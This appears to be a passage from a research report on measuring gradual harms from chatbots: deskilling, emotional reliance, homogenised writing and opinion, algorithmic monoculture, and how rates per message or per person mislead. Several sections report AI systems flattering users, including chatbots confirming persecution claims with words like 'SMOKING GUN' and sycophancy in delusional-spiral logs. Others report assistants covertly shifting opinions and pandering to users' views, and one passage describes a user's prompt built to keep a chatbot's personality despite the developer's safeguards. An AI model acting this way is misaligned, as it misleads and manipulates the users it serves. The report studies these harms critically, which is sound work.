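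The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. A single missed adenoma may be serious for the patient, but no single examination would show that the doctor had become less observant.

The study was not randomised, so the fall may have had other causes. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, detection may have varied with the season, or it may already have been declining. The study also covered only one country and two short periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skills after using AI.

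Even if the loss is real, whether patients are worse off overall depends on how often doctors work without AI:

net change = (share of examinations with AI × gain with AI) − (share without AI × loss without AI)

In the Polish data, doctors' detection rate fell by 6 points in examinations without AI. If using AI raised the rate by 6 points, a figure invented for illustration, detection would improve overall once doctors used AI in more than half of their examinations. If AI doesn't improve an experienced doctor's performance, any loss of skill makes patients worse off.

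A Norwegian trial tested whether such a loss lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is simpler than counting adenomas.

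| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced.

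Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have had little to lose, since their results did not improve with AI and they may never have relied on it much. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest lasting loss. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three improved.

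Learners who rely on AI may never build the skill in the first place. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of roughly 1,000 high-school students, published by Bastani and colleagues in 2025. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI.

Randomisation makes this stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study. But results from a chatbot that will do the exercise for a student are weak evidence about one designed to give hints, and the exam didn't measure whether the students caught up later. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports similar results from randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which AI help improved performance at first, but people then did worse without it and gave up more often. Liu suggests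 that people come to expect immediate answers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release and millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform. It also finds that AI reduced study time and learning, though it relies on natural differences between problems and levels of supervision instead of random assignment.

### Rising, level or fading

To find out whether harm builds up, researchers have to measure the same effect several times and see whether the difference between two groups keeps growing, levels off or shrinks.

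*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial. The researchers altered the internal calculations of an openly available model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to acting very eager for a relationship with the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

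Some effects faded while others grew, as these differences on 100-point scales show.

| Measure | Groups compared | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | Warm versions against cold ones | 11 points (session 1) | 4 points (session 20) |
| Reliance on the chatbot | Personal talk against politics | 7.2 points (week 1) | 10.1 points (week 4) |
| Comfort in confiding in it | Personal talk against politics | 4.2 points (week 1) | 9.3 points (week 4) |

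"Reliance" here includes acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Participants also became sadder when conversations ended, by about 1.9 points a week, and the increase was steeper with the warmer versions. Most of that increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than steadily growing attachment.

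Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. Individual ratings fluctuate, so some people will show this pattern by chance, which makes the comparison between groups more useful than the 23%. One more person showed the pattern for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one. At that ratio, 100 million users would include about nine million extra people with the pattern. But the pattern is a change in ratings, and nobody has shown that people who show it come to harm.

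Over the month, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. Given the margins of error, any difference is at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. This doesn't contradict the deactivation trial, which stopped regular users from using AI assistants at all, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared one kind of short daily chat with another.

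They also ran a second trial in which people had only one conversation. A month later, a warm chatbot had made no significant difference to how much people wanted AI companionship in future, whereas a month of daily conversations had raised that wish by 5.8 points. The second trial couldn't establish whether the effect of a single conversation wears off. If the month's 21 sessions had contributed equally and nothing had faded, each would have added only about 0.3 points, far too little to detect.

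Ibrahim and colleagues report that the preference for advice in their three-week study appeared early and then stayed level, so multiplying the first week's shift by three would greatly overstate the shift in the third week. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them rose slowly in that study, most steeply in the flattering group, but it declined in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The difference may come from the models or the topics, and it makes any general claim about people growing closer to chatbots unreliable.

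In the Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people's habits were fairly stable over a year. Heavy users mostly remained heavy users, though 108 of the 439 people who answered twice had stopped using chatbots altogether. Two surveys a year apart can't show whether any harm grew steadily or appeared in the first month and stayed the same.

A level effect is therefore the best assumption for reliance on advice. Emotional reliance seems to rise over at least the first month, even as the pleasure fades, but no trial has yet shown a loss of well-being that grows with it. Some of the damage may also be reversible. If regular users become less lonely within two weeks of stopping, part of their loneliness depends on their current use and not on how many conversations they have had. The Norwegian doctors' results suggest that skills can recover too. A level harm can still be serious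 for someone who never stops, because it lasts as long as the habit does.

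## Harm found only in the group, with homogenised opinion as the example

Flattery from a chatbot can leave a woman estranged from her brother, and dependence on it can lead her to stop ringing her friends. An assessor can add up such harms because particular people suffer them. Homogenisation is a loss of variety across people in what they write, think or decide. It may leave no individual harms to add up, because each person can get a better answer from a chatbot than she would have found alone, even as the group's answers become more alike.

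Suppose a town council asks four residents what to do with a disused railway station. Without AI, they would have suggested a library, a climbing hall, a music school and a food market. With a chatbot's help, all four write better proposals, but three of them propose a food market. Each resident is pleased with her proposal, but the council has two ideas to choose from instead of four and won't find out what the other two were.

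### Variety as a property of a group

One proposal can be original or dull, but only a set of proposals can be varied. *The convergence paradox* warns against confusing the two levels, since the people in a very uniform market may each still feel distinctive. A common way to measure variety is to compare every member of the group with every other:

average similarity = sum of the similarities of all pairs ÷ number of pairs

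Four proposals make six pairs. If a pair scores 1 for the same idea and 0 for different ideas, a lower average means a more varied group. The average is 0 without AI. With AI, three people propose a market, so three of the six pairs match and the average is 0.5. If any one of the three had proposed something else, only one pair would match and the average would fall to 0.17. All three are therefore equally responsible for the lost variety, but none of them would have reduced it if the other two had proposed something different.

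Texts are rarely identical or entirely different, so researchers measure how similar they are. They usually have a language model turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. They then treat two lists as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) measures style instead, using the average difference between authors' patterns of language. Two answers to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary whoever writes them, so neither measure means much unless the assessor knows how similar the answers would have been without AI.

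### Better stories that are more alike

Much of the research on this trade-off follows an experiment that Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Each person was randomly assigned to write alone, to be offered one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, or to be offered up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had been able to use AI.

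Offering writers one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and offering five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story, rose by 3.7% with one idea and 9.0% with five. Writers who had scored low on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while those who had scored high gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser then measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with five. These increases are small, but they are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among people writing alone. Writers had stayed fairly close to what GPT-4 gave them, and offering more ideas did little to restore variety.

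Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. Only people who read many of the stories lose out. Someone who reads just one probably gets a better story.

Later studies mostly agree. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety.

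### How alike the models are

The stories might still have been alike if people had consulted different models instead of all using GPT-4. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations with ChatGPT, 50 times each to every model they tested, and reported 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, so switching models added little variety. Two models produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about wealth and success, though both belong to the Qwen family.

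Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but these are a poor baseline for judging 0.8 because most of the pairs answer different questions. Jiang and colleagues present them only as a guide to the scale. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the raw numbers suggest.

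Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. This could be a failure of imagination or a faithful copy of human habit, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. To find out which, the researchers asked a small number of people online, but they discarded the answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

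Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and more than 100 people, according to heise online's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that the models matched or beat people on individual tasks, but their answers were more alike than people's. This is better evidence that models are less varied than people, at least on short tests.

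### Alike in wording

People can rewrite or reject what a model gives them, so similar output from models need not lead to similar work from users. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 pieces of code submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. Code is useful because a researcher can separate how a program is written from the method it uses.

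Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices. Programmers already had a popular joke about 42, from Douglas Adams' novel, and use of the number rose faster after ChatGPT appeared. By May 2026, 91.9% of submissions that set such a number used 42. Variable names and routine steps such as loading data also became more alike, but Burtch found no significant narrowing over time in the contestants' methods.

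The evidence on methods is somewhat mixed. When Burtch compared contests directly, those with more signs of AI-written comments also had slightly more similar methods, although the association was about half as large as the one for wording. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something others have missed, so the finding may not apply to most workplaces, which don't have leaderboards.

Burtch suggests that contestants choose the method themselves and leave the details to the assistant, so only the details converge. If he is right, opinions and decisions will stay varied as long as people form them before they ask an assistant. The residents who asked the chatbot what to do with the station took the idea itself from its answer.

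Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes a study of more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, Reddit stories and political speeches. The study found that writing styles became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while the overall meaning did not change.

Much of the change in writing could come from text that people paste in without absorbing it, so speech is a better test of whether people have adopted the model's words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts. To estimate how often speakers would have used each word without ChatGPT, they combined the trends of other words that had previously followed a similar path. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve", a word early ChatGPT models used often, was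 about 44% above the estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It then fell to 15% below the estimate, around the time people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI. Use of other words common in ChatGPT's output, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed high.

The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

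Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT conversations and found that people adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as they would to another person. The danger to variety therefore comes more from how many people a chatbot talks to than from how strongly it influences each one. A million people who copy one chatbot will drift the same way, while they could stay varied if each copied a different friend. Even so, a rise in one word doesn't show that speech as a whole has become less varied, and the decline in the use of "delve" suggests that speakers resist once they notice.

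### Alike in opinion

AI can change the opinion in a text without changing the writer's mind. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among people who had the chatbot write much of the text. But these people chose to rely on it heavily, and people with no strong view may have been the most willing to do so.

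Their second test avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models revise them using the expert comments the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and changed the essays in different directions. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in the same direction, even when they were told to correct only the grammar. Someone who read the revised essays to learn what students thought would find less disagreement than there was.

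Researchers have to ask writers afterwards to find out what they believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side.

Members of the same team tested the idea again with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). In one of the two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some with an assistant whose suggested phrases favoured the tests. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the opinions of people who had the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale,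 than those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. In the other experiment, on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, warning people about the bias made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions thought them reasonable and balanced.

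These experiments show that one assistant can move many people's opinions in the same direction, but not that their opinions become more alike. Suppose three people start at 2, 3 and 4 on the five-point scale, and the assistant argues for 5. If each moves up by half a point, they end at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, closer to the assistant's position but as far apart as before. If each instead moves halfway to 5, they end at 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and the gaps between them have halved. The average shift alone doesn't show whether the gaps narrowed. The researchers also deliberately biased the assistant, and an ordinary chatbot may lean less or in different directions on different topics.

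*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) directly measured how much 188 people's values differed from one another, before and after they talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or took part without AI. By the last measurement, the spread of people's value profiles had fallen by 8% to 22% in the three chatbot groups and risen by 11.5% in the group without AI. People in the chatbot groups became more alike in how strongly they held their values, but there was no evidence that they had come to rank them in the same order. Part of the difference between the chatbot groups and the group without AI comes from the rise in the latter, which is hard to explain.

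Chatbots might even push opinions apart, since a chatbot that flatters everyone will tell people on opposing sides that they are right. In *AI Pandering*, researchers used language models to play users with various political views, and the chatbots moved towards the user's starting opinion in 60% to 90% of conversations. But a *Financial Times* analysis, also with simulated users, found that chatbots on average steered committed partisans on both sides away from extreme beliefs, even when the chatbots knew the user's politics, according to Hvylya. Because both studies simulated their users, they show how chatbots behave but not whether they change people's opinions.

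In *DeliberationBench* (2026), real people had 4,088 conversations with AI models about American politics and AI policy. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views, and the changes resembled those in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue with one another and with experts. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but there was no sign that the chatbot conversations did.

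Chatbots can shift opinions, but the evidence that they are making a whole population's opinions more alike is weak. There is much stronger evidence that they are making people's wording more alike.

### Errors that everyone makes together

When people make decisions, the cost of being alike is easier to state. Suppose 1,000 doctors face the same question about whether two drugs are safe together, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, about 10 of them get it wrong, and the number almost always falls between 2 and 20. Now suppose that all of them follow one AI model that is also wrong 1% of the time. On 99 questions out of 100 nobody errs, and on the other one all 1,000 do. The average is the same:

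independent doctors: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 errors

one shared model: (0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × 1,000) = 10 errors

A test that measures only accuracy would rate the two arrangements as equally safe. They are equally safe if each error harms one patient and the harms don't affect one another. But ten poisoned patients can each find a hospital bed, while a thousand on the same day may not, in which case some who would have survived will die. Even if only half of the doctors follow the model, about 505 of the 1,000 err at once when it is wrong.

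Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Suppose a patient asks three doctors who are each wrong 10% of the time, and follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three follow the same model, and it is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time too, and the doctors' agreement gives her false confidence. The model would serve her better only if it were wrong less than 2.8% of the time. But a developer who discovers an error in the model can correct it for every doctor at once.

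Something like this may already be happening in science. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. These reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. If two of a paper's three reviewers used similar models, the editors received fewer independent opinions than they thought.

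Economists and computer scientists call reliance on a shared algorithm algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop, where one disease can destroy everything. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, examines how monoculture affects the people the algorithm judges. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If they judge independently, all five reject the same good applicant only one time in 100,000. If they share one program, this happens one time in ten. Each employer is as accurate as before, but an applicant the program wrongly rejects may be unable to find work at all. This harm arises from the group's shared choice and falls on individual applicants, but no single employer's records would reveal it. Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same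 people, while the results for systems built on the same general-purpose model were mixed.

Monoculture can do damage even if the shared algorithm is better than the people it replaces and never fails dramatically. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this for a model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In an invented example, two firms hire in random order, each choosing one of three candidates, only one of whom is excellent. A shared algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. For a firm's own managers, the figures are 50%, 25% and 25%, but their errors are independent of the algorithm's and of the other firm's. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

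| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own managers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 40% | 47.5% |
| Firm uses its own managers | 37.5% | 40.6% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. The excellent candidate then gets one of the jobs 80% of the time, compared with about 81% if both firms had relied on their managers. When the firms share a ranking, the second firm repeats the first one's mistake, whereas its own managers would have judged the remaining candidates independently.

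A loss of one percentage point is small, and the theory doesn't imply that losses must be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in that market. It leaves open how harmful monoculture is in other models. Neither result covers rare failures in which many decision-makers go wrong at once.

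### When agreement is an improvement

Less variety of opinion is a gain when a question has a known answer. If a thousand people each hold a different belief about the safe dose of a painkiller, most are wrong, and a chatbot that persuades them all of the correct dose does some good. Less variety can also be a gain when people disagree more fiercely than their reasons justify. In two experiments by Hruschka and Appel (2026), a chatbot that argued against people's political views made their positions less extreme. When its replies also showed good listening, people became more willing to talk to opponents.

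Variety is most valuable when nobody knows the answer yet. Suppose exactly one of ten possible treatments for a disease works, and the most promising has a 20% chance of being the one. If ten research teams each ask the same model for the best bet, they will all test the same treatment and have a 20% chance between them of finding the cure. If each team tests a different treatment, one of them is certain to find it. The model gave each team the best advice for a team working alone, but nine of the ten would have had to ignore it to guarantee that the group found the cure.

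There is some evidence of this in science. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study in which AI use was associated with much higher output and more citations for individual scientists, but a narrower range of topics across science as a whole. Chatbots could have a similar effect on everyone else. They expose people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search does, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026).

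Dissent is valuable because a group can correct a shared mistake only if someone in it thinks differently. An assessor can therefore count lost variety as harm when it removes a possible discovery or an independent check, and needn't count it as harm whenever two emails read alike.

AI can also widen variety. Burtch cites research on a large art platform where image generators narrowed some features of people's work and broadened others. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. 刘 (2026) reports in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* that many people now avoid words that sound like AI so that others won't mistake their writing for a machine's.

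The residents in the railway station example could have asked the chatbot for something unusual, but none of them had much reason to. A food market is a sensible proposal even if two neighbours have also proposed it. Only the council sees all four proposals, and it could ask each resident to start from a different need. A chatbot's developer could do something similar for millions of users through the system prompt.

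## Choosing the unit of analysis

An assessor who worries about terrorism can count attacks. For harm that involves no attack, the main candidates are messages, conversations, incidents, people, histories of use and whole populations. The choice affects how large a harm looks and whether it shows up at all. Suppose a woman who asked a chatbot about her brother keeps consulting it for a year. The assessor would see her case differently depending on the unit.

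| Unit | What the assessor would see of her case | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A kind reply telling her that her feelings are valid | One reply and the question before it |
| Conversation | A chatbot that takes her side for eight turns and never asks about her brother | A full transcript |
| Incident | Nothing, unless the quarrel ends in something that gets into the news | A public report |
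| Person | A woman who no longer speaks to her brother | A survey, or records linked to her account |
| History of use | A year in which she asks the chatbot more and her friends less | All her transcripts in order, and facts about her life outside them |
| Population | More estranged siblings than one would expect | Repeated surveys or official records |

### Messages

Messages are the easiest unit to test, because a developer can give two versions of a model the same prompts and grade the replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of replies that followed the company's guidelines from 50% to 97% in a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. Grading is partly subjective, however, and clinicians judging whether replies about mental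 health were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Replies that each follow every guideline can still harm a user who receives dozens of them in a week. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, says that tests of single sessions miss harms such as entrenched beliefs and gradual over-reliance, because these come from many small nudges. Families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, and rarely mention a single catastrophic reply.

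### A million and a half conversations

A transcript shows where an exchange is heading. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment", which they define as a person coming to hold less accurate beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, in three forms:

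- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming that a neighbour is spying on them.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, for instance by sending a break-up message that the chatbot wrote.

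To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, a system in which language models read the transcripts and people see only ratings and summaries of similar cases. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study covers ordinary use. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations from "none" to "severe" on each form of disempowerment potential. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including emotional attachment and dependence.

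Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgment distortion in about 1 in 2,100, and for action distortion in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each form. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

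Grading replies separately would also miss some patterns in the transcripts. In most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the problem grew over time. A user would mention a suspicion, Claude would confirm it, and the user would build a larger theory on the confirmation. Value judgment distortion was usually steadier, with users asking for one verdict after another about the same situation.

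#### How far to trust the rates

To check Opus's ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, making 350 labels. Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is good enough to find broad patterns, but it only weakly supports a rate as low as 1 in 1,300. That rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of conversations as severe, those errors alone could account for the entire figure, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate of 1%. OpenAI describes the same difficulty with its own estimates. When a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

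In the other direction, a separate test found that the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, but some of the severe cases are hard to explain as rating errors. According to the summaries, Claude answered elaborate claims of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over dozens of exchanges.

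#### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to a patient's position with a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and knows more than the patient, so the potential is high, but whether the patient loses anything depends on how the doctor uses that power. Likewise, someone in a crisis who lets Claude plan her whole week may get a sensible plan and be glad of it afterwards.

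The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%, but none for value judgments. They think these figures are probably too low, because a person who regrets taking advice may never return to say so. Anthropic describes such signs as reasonable evidence rather than confirmation, since nobody followed the users outside the chat.

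Users' ratings are a poor substitute for tracking what happens to users afterward. In a separate set of conversations rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or judgments, but stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. A developer who watched only the ratings might therefore notice the actions users regretted but miss the false beliefs.

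In more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This was soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months, so new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

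Improvements in the models could explain part of the trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 300 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model makes those complaints disappear, the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7%, although the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain the whole trend, because the rates also rose within those topics.

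### Why incident databases favour harms with a culprit

An incident report starts from damage that somebody noticed, so it can show who was hurt and how. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 reported incidents from two public databases and found that most harmed people who had not used the AI system themselves. An assessor who counts only messages, conversations or users will miss those people.

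Li, Bickersteth and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of 499 incidents from two incident databases. They recorded over-reliance as a harm once and addiction once. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden. A fake video of a company director has a date, a victim and a criminal, so a journalist can easily write about it. A woman who gradually phones her friends less often is unlikely to make the news. The researchers note that sensational harms such as deepfakes may be over-reported, while harms that accumulate over months or years are unlikely to get into the databases at all.

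The coding may have further undercounted less visible harms, since it recorded at most two harms per incident and kept the most severe when there were more. An assessor can therefore conclude from the 198 cases that malicious use does damage, but not that it does 198 times as much as over-reliance. The databases also don't record how many conversations took place without an incident, so an assessor can't use them to calculate an incident rate.

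### The people behind a rate

A rate per conversation doesn't reveal how many people are affected. Suppose a typical user has 260 conversations a year, about one every working day, and that 1 in 1,300 has severe reality distortion potential. The average is then

260 ÷ 1,300 = 0.2 flagged conversations per person per year

If every conversation carries the same independent risk, the share of users with at least one flagged conversation is

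1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^260 ≈ 18%

An average of 0.2 flagged conversations per user could also mean that 1% of users have 20 each and everybody else has none. Among 100 million users, the same average could therefore mean 18 million people affected, most of them once, or one million people affected 20 times each. Someone whose suspicion Claude confirms once may soon forget it, while someone who gets 20 confirmations in a year may be losing touch with reality. An assessor can't distinguish these situations using only the conversation rate, and Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations from the same user.

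In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The rate for users is five times the rate for messages, which makes the same behaviour sound more serious. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was 1.2 million people.

With both rates, an assessor who also knows how many messages people send can work out how concentrated the problem is:

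flagged messages per affected user = messages per user × message rate ÷ user rate

If the average user sends 50 messages a week, an invented figure, then affected users average 50 × 0.03% ÷ 0.15% = 10 messages flagged for emotional attachment. If those messages were scattered at random across all users, about 1.5% of users would have at least one, ten times OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. Assuming 50 messages a week, emotional attachment is therefore concentrated in a small group.

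Even a count of people can mislead if it restarts every week. The 0.15% could be the same people all year or a different group each week. If the group were different each week, about 7.5% of steady users would show the signs at some point in the year. One person may also have several accounts, since the woman may talk about her brother with one company's chatbot and about her husband with another's.

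Counting people also helps when researchers can survey them, because they can learn, for example, whether someone still speaks to her brother. But asking her once doesn't show whether the chatbot affected that relationship.

### What a history of use adds

An assessor who has a person's conversations in order can look for changes over time and for links between conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of them asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the developer's safeguards. The user pasted the message into one new conversation after another, revising it along the way, until the chatbot called it a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". A reviewer who read only one of those conversations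 would have seen a strange first message but not the earlier conversations that produced it.

The researchers had a language model look for 28 kinds of behaviour in the logs and compared its labels with their own on 560 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy. Conversations went on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or longer conversations may be more likely to become romantic.

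These histories show what a severe case looks like, but not how common such cases are. The participants were volunteers, many of them from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The study therefore had no comparison group of heavy users who weren't harmed. If 80% of the messages those users receive are also sycophantic, sycophancy alone doesn't explain why these 19 people were harmed.

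#### Acceptable replies and sustained use

Histories of use are central to Li, Jiang and Liu's argument in their paper on accumulative risk. They describe a mistake they call "trajectory neglect", in which assessors underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. Testers may sample a model's replies, find none unacceptable, and conclude that the model is safe for sustained use. That conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody has examined sustained use. Longer test conversations don't help if the testers grade only the final answer.

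Li, Jiang and Liu give three reasons why this kind of harm is hard to see.

1. Salience. A tester can copy a dangerous answer and show it to colleagues. A user's gradual loss of confidence in her own judgment leaves no such evidence.
2. Attribution. As with loneliness among heavy users, a chatbot may be the cause of a change, a response to it, or both. Longitudinal trials can help to separate these possibilities.
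3. Measurement. A test of outputs has a clear target and a repeatable way of scoring. Researchers who study users must choose an outcome, a baseline, a length of time and a change large enough to matter, and an average across all users can hide a group that is badly affected.

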